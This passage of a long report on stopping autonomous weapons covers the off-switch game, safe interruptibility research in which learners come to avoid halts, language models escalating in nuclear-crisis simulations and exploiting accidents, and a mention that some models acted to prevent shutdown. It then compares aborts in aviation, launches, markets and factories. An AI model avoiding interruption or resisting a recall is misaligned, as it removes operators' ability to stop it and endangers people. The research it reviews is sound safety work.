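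Now let the person make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad.

**value of deferring = 0.9 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × e = 0.9 − 1.1e**

Deferring to a person beats acting only while the person's error rate, *e*, is below about 0.18. Deferring is worth 0.79 if the person errs 10 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent it is worth 0.57, and the robot would do better, by its own estimate, to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

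The model does not include time pressure, but its arithmetic implies that if hurrying a weapon's operator raises the error rate from 10 to 30 per cent, the machine no longer has an incentive to wait for that operator. A machine that is more confident in its own judgement has even less incentive to wait.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Highest error rate at which deferring still wins |
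|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 46% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 2% |

The value of deferring also depends on the kind of error the operator makes. Suppose the operator judges perfectly but sometimes runs out of time. Under veto control, the action then goes ahead, so deferring never does worse than the 0.7 from acting at once. Under consent control, running out of time cancels the action, and deferring does worse than acting at once if this happens more than 22 per cent of the time. A machine built on this model would therefore have a reason to bypass an operator with a veto who panicked and stopped too many sound attacks, but not one who was merely slow.

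Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic pattern of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the example, a wrong attack costs twice what a sound one gains, so such a person would let few wrong attacks through but stop more of the sound ones. The robot becomes indifferent between waiting and acting when the person stops about 21 per cent of sound actions and lets through about 6 per cent of bad ones. If the robot's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve, the general result is:

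**gain from deferring = variance × responsiveness − |expected value| × chance of being overruled**

Variance measures how unsure the robot is. Responsiveness measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its true value rises. Someone who pressed the switch at random would have a responsiveness of zero, and the robot would gain nothing by waiting for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

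A designer could try to make a weapon defer more by increasing its uncertainty. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot achieves less for the person it serves when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The model also covers only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. A weapon usually has another source in its own sensors, although a radar cannot detect whether the commander still wants the attack.

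### Learning to avoid the button

The robot in the off-switch game works out in advance whether to allow a halt. Other programs could learn to avoid halts without such reasoning, through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside. If the interrupted trips earn nothing, the average reward for going outside falls from 1 to 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

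A drone's route planner could learn similar behavior. Suppose it earns a point for each completed mission. On an open route with a good radio link, operators abort 15 of every 100 missions and the enemy shoots down five drones, so 80 succeed. In a valley with no link, operators can't abort, and the enemy shoots down ten, so 90 succeed. The planner will learn to choose the valley, even if its programmers never mentioned aborts.

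One fix is to leave aborted missions out of the score. The open route then succeeds in 80 of 85 missions (94 per cent) and scores higher than the valley. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes is likely to introduce another bias. For instance, a drone whose mission was going badly could protect its average by provoking an abort.

They define a learner as *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training do not change what it eventually learns to do. It should end up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Their method makes the interruption part of the program instead of part of the world the learner learns about. When someone interrupts the learner, a separate set of instructions temporarily takes over. A designer would specify the safe halt state in those instructions, which might make a robot step back from a cliff or stop moving.

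Whether the learner ignores the interruption depends on how it updates its estimates of what each move is worth. Suppose a robot reaches a point where its best next move is worth 10, but an operator forces it to stop, which is worth 0. Q-learning credits the earlier step with the 10, because it uses the value of the best move available. Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the move that actually followed, so it credits the earlier step with the 0. Over many interruptions, a robot using Sarsa therefore learns to avoid places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

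*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test of this problem. A program crosses a grid to reach a goal, and one square on the way has a 50 per cent chance of halting it. A longer path leads over a button that disables the halt. A program that only maximises its reward takes the longer path to press the button, while a safely interruptible one ignores it.

The proof for Q-learning has conditions that a weapon might not meet. The program must be able to reach every situation from any other, which is impossible for a drone that destroys itself. It must also keep exploring, so it has to disobey some stop commands while it is learning. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it may ignore one command in ten after 100 visits to a situation, and one in 100 after 10,000 visits. Those rates are tolerable in a simulator but hardly in a live-fire exercise. Engineers can avoid the problem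 by finishing the training before they add the stop, unless the weapon goes on learning in the field.

Safe interruptibility also means that the operator has to keep intervening. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep going out in the rain, and someone would have to fetch it each time. A drone that planned as if no one would halt it might not save enough battery for the flight home.

When several machines learn together, halting one can teach the others to prevent later halts. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes an imagined case of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns that following too closely keeps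 both cars moving fast. Adam then becomes too afraid to use his brake even when there is snow on the road, although it still works.

When several self-driving cars learn on the same road, halting one can distort what the others learn, even if each car's learning method is safe on its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the cars can avoid this if they can detect one another's interruptions and discard the affected experiences from their training. In a group of drones, each would need to know when an operator had halted another, and an enemy who jammed that signal would also disrupt what the drones learned.

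### Advice from language models

A language model that advises a headquarters controls no weapon itself but influences decisions before weapons are used, by recommending whether to attack, wait or give way. Researchers test this with simulated crises in which models act as governments or advise them.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of invented countries while another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that all five showed a statistically significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. Xu and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 for 12 newer models.

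In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested later models over longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne gave them. Concessions scored below zero, tactical nuclear use started at 450, and full strategic war scored 1,000.

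The models never chose any of the eight concessions, so when they de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. The mildest action they took was "Return to Start Line", which scores zero and made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. Nuclear threats seldom made the opponent ease off. Opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action.

Nine of the games had no explicit deadline and 12 had one. The table counts wins against other models, and the last column gives the highest score each model typically reached in a game.

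| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Typical peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | About 850 in both |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 175 without, 900 with |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Varied widely |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one, and this twice raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to 1,000, the level for full nuclear war. Gemini was the only model to choose full nuclear war itself.

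Accidents gave the models a chance to pull back, since only the side responsible knew that the accident was unintended. Payne quotes several cases in which a model planned to exploit the accident instead. Gemini, for example, reasoned that its opponent would now think it more reckless than it was, and that it could use this impression to secure the territory it had gained.

The deadlines in GPT-5.2's games came with particular scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios. The games with deadlines included a threat to the regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, either of which might cause escalation without a deadline. Payne largely concludes that deadlines make GPT-5.2 dangerous. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether they do.

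These deadlines also differ from an operator's countdown because they did not shorten the time a model had to think about each move. A 20-turn limit gave a losing model a known point at which its defeat would become final, and a player in that position has little to lose by gambling. The result is more relevant to a government facing an ultimatum than to a crew with 18 seconds to judge a radar track.

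In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single questions instead of running whole games. They used 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In half the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of answers. Most of GLM's nuclear choices were threats.

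In this study, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, more than any other model. It was also the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent. Its frequent choice of no escalation is consistent with Payne's finding about concessions, because declining to escalate gives nothing to the opponent. The models in this study also had no game to win, and Payne tested a different version of Gemini.

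A commander who asked one of these models the same question twice might well get different answers. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike made three of the models choose nuclear options more often, though none of those sentences set a deadline.

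### Sunk costs and anchoring in language models

An adviser that stuck with a failing plan would be of little use to someone deciding whether to abort. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on a version of the investment task Barry Staw used with people in the 1970s. The model played a finance executive dividing $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had received $10 million five years earlier. In half the trials the model had made that first investment itself, and in the other half a predecessor had. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the previously funded division.

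| Who made the first investment | If it had done badly | If it had done well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Unlike the people Staw studied, the model put slightly less money into a failing division when it had chosen that division itself. As an adviser to another executive, it supported none of 500 proposals to reinvest in a failing division, but it also supported only 12.6 per cent of proposals to move the money out, so it may have been rejecting proposals in general.

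The result changed when Barkett and colleagues gave the model a role. In another 2,000 trials, they told it that it was an executive who had championed one division for over 20 years. The division was now failing, and the executive's stock options, reputation and job depended on it. He was also going through a divorce and paying a child's tuition. The model gave the division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60 per cent in 97 per cent of trials.

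This experiment changed too many details at once to show which one mattered. For example, the stock options gave the executive a selfish reason to prop up the division, apart from any sunk cost. The result still gives a headquarters reason to ask a model for an outside opinion, because a model instructed to answer as the officer who planned the operation may give more stubborn advice.

Barkett and colleagues also report that two copies of the model discussing the decision as equals escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one copy was in charge. The average allocations reported for the two groups, 0.992 and 0.462, cannot produce the reported overall average of 0.487, because the groups were almost the same size. The 99.2 per cent figure is weak evidence until someone resolves this discrepancy, but if correct, it would be alarming for any system that relies on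 several models to check one another.

Other models have shown the bias without any such role. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues, in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the question mentioned sunk costs, even though abandoning them had the higher expected value. Differences in the models or the question wording could explain why o4-mini's results conflict with these. None of Barkett's experiments varied the deadline, so they do not show whether time pressure would make o4-mini more or less willing to stop.

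The evidence for anchoring is more consistent. Researchers usually test for it by mentioning an arbitrary number before asking for an estimate, then checking whether the estimate moves towards that number. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) examined the probabilities that six open-source models assigned to different answers, which can reveal an influence too small to change the final answer. The anchors mostly shifted the probabilities in the expected direction, but the effect varied substantially in size between models.

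*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found anchoring weakest in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Asking models to reason was also the best remedy tested, though none removed the effect entirely. But reasoning takes time. If it added ten seconds to a recommendation, an operator with an 18-second veto window would have eight left. An arbitrary number in a question is also a much simpler influence than a "hostile" label on a radar track, which usually carries some real information.

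### What this says about weapons in the field

None of the language models in these studies controlled a weapon, and nobody tried to stop one partway through an attack. In other tests, some language models have acted to prevent people from shutting them down. No public report seems to describe a fielded weapon that did the same to finish its mission.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) argues that a unit ordered to "defend at all costs" could disregard a recall because it conflicts with that objective. The scenario is invented and the paper offers no data, but the reasoning matches that of the off-switch game, in which a machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing from a person who might overrule it. The danger depends on the design, since a missile with a fixed flight program does not calculate whether obeying a recall would serve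 its objective.

The failed stops on record have more ordinary causes, such as confusion over a battery's mode, unheeded calls to cease fire and lost radio links. Better software behavior would not have prevented any of them, but it will matter more as armed forces field weapons that plan their own routes, divide targets among themselves or keep learning after delivery.

Armed forces could look for the problem before then by sending halts at random moments in trials and recording whether each command arrived, how long the weapon took to stop, what state it ended in and whether another weapon took over its target. They could also check whether a route planner chooses routes through places without a radio link more often after operators have aborted many missions. They would need many trials, because even 300 successful halts in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1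 per cent.

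## What holds in aviation, spaceflight, markets and factories show

Armed forces have little experience of halting autonomous weapons, but airlines, launch sites, stock exchanges and car factories regularly halt operations and often record what happens. People in these settings who have a clear right to stop frequently don't use it. Airline pilots, for example, abandon only about 3 per cent of the landing approaches that their companies' rules require them to abandon.

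| Action | Who may stop it | Time to decide | Main cost of stopping | Can it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Usually the captain | Seconds | At high speed, running off the runway | Only from the start |
| Landing | Often either pilot | Seconds to minutes | Fuel, delay and some risk | Yes, with a new approach |
| Rocket countdown | Many members of the launch team | Hours, shrinking to seconds | A missed launch window | Often |
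| Rocket in flight | A safety officer or an onboard computer | Seconds | The rocket | No |
| Share trading | The exchanges, under a preset rule | None needed | Investors cannot trade | Usually, after a fixed pause |
| Car assembly | Any worker on the line | About a minute | Lost production | Yes |

### Take-offs and the decision speed

Before every take-off the crew works out a speed called V1. It is the highest speed at which they can begin to stop and still have enough runway, and the lowest at which they can lose an engine and still take off safely. A pilot or an automatic voice calls out "V1" when the aircraft reaches it. If the crew hasn't begun to stop by then, they continue the take-off unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly, for instance because several engines have failed.

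Pilots have fewer reasons to stop as the aircraft speeds up. According to *Rejecting a takeoff after V1…why does it (still) happen?* (van Es, 2010), some airlines and manufacturers tell pilots to stop for any fault up to about 80 or 100 knots, and from there to V1 only for an engine failure or a problem that affects control. Most modern aircraft also suppress some warnings from about 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet, so that a minor fault does not prompt a dangerous stop.

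Crews reject about one take-off in 1,800, and almost 90 per cent of these rejections happen below 100 knots. A long-haul pilot may go 25 years between rejected take-offs. To study the rare, late rejections, van Es collected 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90 per cent of these cases, the aircraft did not stop on the runway.

| Late rejected take-offs | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
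|---|---|---|
| Crew should have continued | 51% | 44% |
| Crew was right to stop | 33% | 32% |
| Unclear | 16% | 24% |
| Crew decided before V1 but acted after it | 17% | 11% |
| Reason had nothing to do with an engine | 77% | 82% |

The sample leaves out late stops that were too uneventful to count as serious incidents, so 90 per cent is not the failure rate for all late stops. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit air-safety group, describes a Boeing 737 whose first officer rejected the take-off after V1 because he believed the aircraft was unsafe to fly. The aircraft stopped 500 metres from the end of a 3,000-metre runway. The Dutch Safety Board neither faulted nor condoned his decision.

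Pilots can take several seconds to act after recognising a problem. In five accidents for which van Es gives times, the delay was between 0.8 and 4 seconds. In a Qantas simulator study from 1970, 65 per cent of pilots reacted within two seconds of the first call that an engine had failed, but 17 per cent took more than four. An airliner typically gains three to six knots every second at this stage of the takeoff run. If V1 is 140 knots, and the aircraft gains four knots a second and brakes at three metres per second squared, a three-second delay lengthens the stop by about 380 metres.

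Judging the problem is harder than reacting to it. Simulator training has concentrated on engine failures, which pilots can check on their instruments, but about four-fifths of the late stops had other causes. In one of these, at Frankfurt, a burst tyre caused violent vibration that the captain later said was unlike any he had known. He concluded that the aircraft could not fly safely and stopped it on the runway.

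An industry training package introduced in 1993 was meant to reduce unnecessary late stops. The rate of accidents and serious incidents then fell by about 25 per cent, though better engines and tyres may explain some of the drop. The share of stops that were mistaken fell only from 51 to 44 per cent, and the share of unclear cases rose by about the same amount, so the training may not have improved pilots' judgement.

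A false abort can also happen without any judgement. At London Gatwick on 28 June 2024, a first officer heard the automatic "V1" call and pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving his hand to the control column. Masson reports in *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun* that the first officer briefly pushed the levers forward again before rejecting the take-off. The aircraft stopped with its brakes on fire and about 700 metres of runway left. The first officer had experience on that type of aircraft and could not explain his action.

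Many airlines allow only the captain to reject a take-off. The rule reduces the number of people who can stop one needlessly, but if the first officer is flying, handing over control may take time the crew does not have.

### Landings that pilots should abandon

An approach is *unstable* if the aircraft is, for example, too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing when it descends past a certain height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. Most airlines then require a *go-around*, in which the crew climbs away and tries again. The crew can do this until they deploy the thrust reversers on the runway. A go-around aborts the landing without ending the flight, and usually takes only some extra fuel and time.

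Flight crews almost never abandon an unstable approach. About 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that crews go around in only about 3 per cent of those cases. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would abandon about 12 of these and land from the other 388.

Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. They multiply the 65 per cent of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83 per cent of those that a go-around would have prevented. But their summary gives the 83 per cent as a share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, and these make up only 33 per cent of accidents. Applying the 83 per cent only to excursions would reduce the estimate to about 27 per cent. Elsewhere they apply a similar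 figure to all approach and landing accidents, so it is uncertain what share of accidents going around could prevent.

The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots for the project to find out why pilots continue unstable approaches. Just over half had recently both flown a go-around and landed from an unstable approach. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to recall one of the two events.

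| Answer | Recalled a go-around | Recalled landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| I agree with my company's rules (1 to 6) | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| I am confident of my ability to go around (1 to 6) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| We made the right decision (1 to 6) | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| My company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |
| My company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |

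Pilots who landed and pilots who went around differed in how dangerous the approach had seemed to them. Those who landed said their experience had influenced them most, while those who went around cited the state of the aircraft. Many pilots considered the official criteria unrealistic, but the table shows that the two groups agreed with the rules to almost the same extent. Few feared a reprimand for going around, so fear of official blame for a false abort does little to explain why pilots landed.

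In the whole sample, 56 per cent of pilots who recalled a go-around said someone had prompted the crew to go around, compared with 13 per cent of those who recalled landing. Pilots who landed were more likely to report feeling pressure from the crew to land, or feeling unable to suggest a go-around because of the other pilot's authority.

Pilots were randomly assigned to recall either a landing or a go-around, but the crews themselves had decided which to do. The crews who went around had more often faced wind shear, poor visibility or a slippery runway, so some of the crews who landed probably judged correctly that they were in less danger. Go-arounds also carry risks. Crews reported that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. The landings that end 97 per cent of unstable approaches therefore can't all be mistakes, though pilots'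 later regrets suggest that many were.

Most of these landings turned out normal, so pilots learned that they could get away with them. Blajev and Curtis call this "normalization of deviance". But a couple of airlines said off the record that their crews obeyed the go-around rule almost every time. If that is true, the usual 3 per cent compliance rate reflects how airlines manage the rule more than what pilots can do.

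Pilots seem to abort takeoffs too readily after a loud bang and to abandon approaches too rarely when they go wrong slowly. The comparison is rough, because van Es studied accidents and incidents, while the 3 per cent figure covers unstable approaches in general. But the pattern fits research on plan continuation, in which people were more likely to persist when conditions changed gradually.

### Holds before a launch

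Space agencies schedule time to resolve doubts before a launch. The countdown for the US space shuttle included several planned holds, when the clock stopped so that engineers could catch up on work or investigate a fault. The last hold began with nine minutes left on the clock and usually lasted more than half an hour. Before the clock restarted, the launch director asked the team responsible for each area, such as propulsion or weather, whether it was ready to launch.

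The launch team also worked from written *launch commit criteria*, which set limits on such things as wind, lightning and tank pressure. Controllers at many stations could call a hold, and because engineers had agreed on the limits well beforehand, a controller who saw a reading outside them did not have to argue for a hold first. The delay a hold caused depended on the launch window. The window for a flight to a space station might be only a few minutes long, so even a short unplanned hold could postpone the launch for a day.

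People had a smaller role in the last seconds before a space shuttle launch. The main engines started about six seconds before lift-off, and computers checked them before lighting the solid-fuel boosters, which could not be turned off once lit. Five times between 1984 and 1994, the computers found a problem and shut the engines down with astronauts on board.

These arrangements failed to stop the launch of Challenger on 28 January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because cold might stiffen the rubber seals in the booster joints. They did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers discussed it privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

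The next morning, a fault in equipment that monitored fire detectors delayed the launch about two hours, and the team inspected the ice on the launch pad. Challenger took off at 36°F (2°C). A booster joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

Conditions for a hold were nearly ideal. The engineers had identified the danger, there was a whole night to discuss it, and waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm compared with losing the crew. But the engineers felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas normally a launch's supporters had to show it was safe. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection.

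If there had been a firm criterion for joint temperature, it could have stopped the Challenger countdown without an argument. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage on earlier flights, then repeatedly waived it. The shuttle had survived each time, much as airliners usually land safely from unstable approaches. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalized deviance in her study of the accident.

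### Destroying a rocket in flight

A rocket that veers off course can fall on a town. For decades, a range safety officer watched each flight from the ground and could send a radio command to destroy the rocket if it crossed a preset boundary. More and more rockets now carry a computer that makes this decision. SpaceX first relied on one for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

One reason for the change is speed. A rocket travelling at 1,000 metres a second covers three kilometres in the three seconds an officer takes to react, so the boundaries have to allow for that distance. An onboard computer can react almost at once. It also removes the need for a command link and for some of the radars and transmitters on the ground, which are expensive to maintain. It can also monitor each of several boosters returning to Earth at the same time.

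A fault in the data link can cause a false abort. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron about four minutes after lift-off because they had stopped receiving data on its position. The rocket was working properly, but a contractor had set up ground equipment incorrectly. Rocket Lab later switched to automated termination.

Automating a stop does not guarantee that it will work. When SpaceX's first full Starship went out of control in April 2023, the automated system set off its explosives in time, but the charges were so weak that the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

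A computer is well suited to this job because officials can define the danger beforehand in terms of position and speed, which instruments measure directly. The computer doesn't have to identify the rocket. When an air-defence system labels a friendly jet as a missile, the error is in the identification, so an automatic boundary would not correct it.

### Markets that halt themselves

Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, rules that suspend trading after a large fall in prices. American regulators adopted them after the crash of October 1987 to give investors time to calm down and gather information, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Under the present rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall halts it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market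 for the day.

China tried a stricter version in January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in its main index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall would end trading for the day. On 4 January, the first day, the index reached both limits, hitting the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, and trading ended for the day within about half an hour, including the halt. Regulators suspended the rule that day.

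Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model to explain how a trading halt might make a fall in prices worse. In it, optimists and pessimists trade with each other to share risk. With no circuit breaker, the share price is an average of what each group thinks the shares are worth, weighted by each group's wealth.

Suppose optimists own 90 per cent of the wealth and value a share at 100, while pessimists value it at 90. The price is 99. If trading is about to stop, optimists who have borrowed to buy shares won't be able to sell if bad news arrives during the halt, so they sell beforehand to reduce their borrowing. When the halt begins, the price falls to 90 because the pessimists' valuation alone sets it.

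Each optimist in the model acts sensibly, but together they push the price towards the limit they are worried about. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. The term applies only if the circuit breaker makes a fall to the limit more likely than the same fall would be without one, since a market near its limit is likely to reach it anyway. In the model, the effect is stronger when pessimists own less of the market. If they owned half of it in the example, the price would start at 95 and fall by only five.

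The final version of the paper, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), adds supporting data, which Vereckey describes. The researchers examined trading in S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow the index, from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a limit, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The model predicts this pattern, but some of it might also occur in any bad fall, even with no limit nearby. In the model, circuit breakers can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on why people trade.

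The evidence from China is mixed. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. However, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior* reports no magnet effect (traders rushing to beat a halt) between the two limits. The second limit was only two percentage points below the first, so a market already falling fast could have reached it in seven minutes without such a rush.

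American exchanges had to stop trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became less volatile after trading resumed, and the index never fell far enough to trigger the 13 per cent halt, although it closed 12 per cent down on 16 March. The working group consisted of exchanges and their industry advisers, who were judging their own rule. Nobody can know how those days would have gone without the rule.

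Researchers at WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders avoided aggressive trading just before these halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. According to *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased right after trading resumed. But the halts also encouraged people to buy the hardest-hit shares, and the paper concludes that the halts were stabilising overall. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working properly and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

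March 2020 was also a poor test of the magnet effect. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, one after a single second, so traders had little time to rush to trade before the halt. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) also shows that when trading stops immediately after an economic announcement, standard methods can't reliably measure how much the news itself moved prices.

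Even a preset halt did not reach every part of the market at once. CME, a Chicago exchange that trades the futures, did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff stopped trading manually about a minute after each halt began. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges cancelled roughly 5,000 trades made after the halts started. A network of weapons could have the same delay, but nobody could undo a missile strike made during it.

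### The cord on the production line

Toyota made stopping an ordinary part of work. On its assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem, such as a bolt that won't tighten, pulls a cord or presses a button. A light comes on and a team leader walks over. The car keeps moving until it reaches the end of that workstation, usually within about a minute. If the leader has solved the problem by then, a second pull cancels the stop. Otherwise that part of the line halts.

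The worker therefore only has to notice that something may be wrong. A second person judges how serious it is, and if that person can't decide in time, the line stops. This is close to consent control, because after the first pull, work continues only if somebody approves. Most pulls don't stop the line, so a mistaken pull does little harm. Workers pull the cord often enough that it becomes routine, and managers learn where problems keep occurring.

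The cord alone doesn't produce this behaviour. In 1984 General Motors and Toyota reopened a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, with many of its former workers. The old management had expected them to keep the line moving whatever happened. Under Toyota's methods they stopped it when they saw a defect, and the quality of the cars improved greatly. But when General Motors tried to copy the system at its plant in Van Nuys, California, managers, who were judged by output, discouraged workers from pulling the cord.

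Fremont also changed its training, job security and relations with the union, so the cord alone does not explain its results. Still, the contrast with Van Nuys suggests that what happens to people after they stop the line affects whether they stop it. The officers who allegedly had to meet daily target quotas in Gaza would have had the same kind of reason not to stop.

### What carries over to war

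A market halt stops buyers and sellers alike, and a car on a halted production line stays where it is, but a hold in war stops only the side that calls it. A missile travelling at 600 metres a second covers nine kilometres during a 15-second pause, and enemy troops can use a longer pause to escape or prepare an attack. Holds are therefore best suited to attacks on targets that will still be there later, such as a bridge or a house, because a commander who suspects an error can usually wait an hour before bombing them.

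A needless stop also does more harm in some settings than in others, which affects how sure a person should be before stopping. If a defect costs a factory 50 times as much as a needless stop, a worker should pull the cord at a 2 per cent chance of a defect. If letting a missile through to a ship would be as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, the operator should stop the ship's gun only when the chance that the target is a friendly jet exceeds 50 per cent. Toyota tells its workers to stop at the slightest doubt, but a ship's crew that followed the same rule could be killed by a missile it chose not to shoot down.

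V1 is a useful idea for armed forces, but its bias towards continuing suits only some weapons. After V1, pilots usually continue the takeoff because stopping may wreck the aircraft. A late attempt to call off a strike on a building usually carries no such risk, and at worst it fails. A crew with a serious doubt should therefore keep trying until the strike can no longer be stopped.

Close air defence is more like a take-off, because a late hold can leave no time to resume firing. A crew could work out in advance the last safe moment to begin a hold. If checking a track takes ten seconds and the last useful firing time is 15 seconds before impact, they should begin a hold only when at least 25 seconds remain, plus any time they need to restart. After that, they should stop firing only if they are confident of an error.

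Armed forces also get far less practice on real cases. Flight recorders let airlines count thousands of unstable approaches that ended safely, whereas American Patriot batteries made only 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Simulators can provide repetition, as they do for pilots, but van Es's findings show the danger of rehearsing one familiar fault. A crew that has practised only with broken transponders may not recognise a false track caused by radar interference.

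Letting many people call a hold would also work well for planned strikes, where an analyst or lawyer may notice something the commander has missed and there is time to listen. It would be less useful to a crew with 18 seconds, who may spend most of that time finding out who has objected and why. Automatic termination would work wherever a sensor can measure the limit, such as the edge of a permitted area, if an enemy can't easily jam or spoof the weapon's navigation.

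An announced hold might also lead to a rush to act before it begins. On 11 November 1918, some Allied commanders kept attacking until the armistice took effect at 11 a.m., though news of it had been spreading for hours. Men died for ground they could have walked across that afternoon. These commanders had different reasons from traders, and one morning is not enough evidence of a magnet effect in war. But a force that announces when a hold will begin should expect that some units, both its own and the enemy's, may hurry to finish what they are doing.

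Permission to stop does not ensure that anyone will, and this lesson depends less on the setting than the others do. Most of the pilots landed despite written rules on when to abandon a landing, and Challenger launched even though its engineers had a whole night to raise objections. Neither group faced an enemy. A military crew with the same formal right to stop and far less time has no obvious reason to do better, unless its commanders check how often people use that right and how they are treated afterwards.

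## Which designs make an abort easier to use

Better design can address some objections to a hurried veto by reducing what is lost when an operator stops an attack, or by giving the operator better information. But there is little direct evidence that any measure proposed so far leads crews to stop more mistaken attacks. Most supporters of these measures either ran no tests or measured other outcomes.

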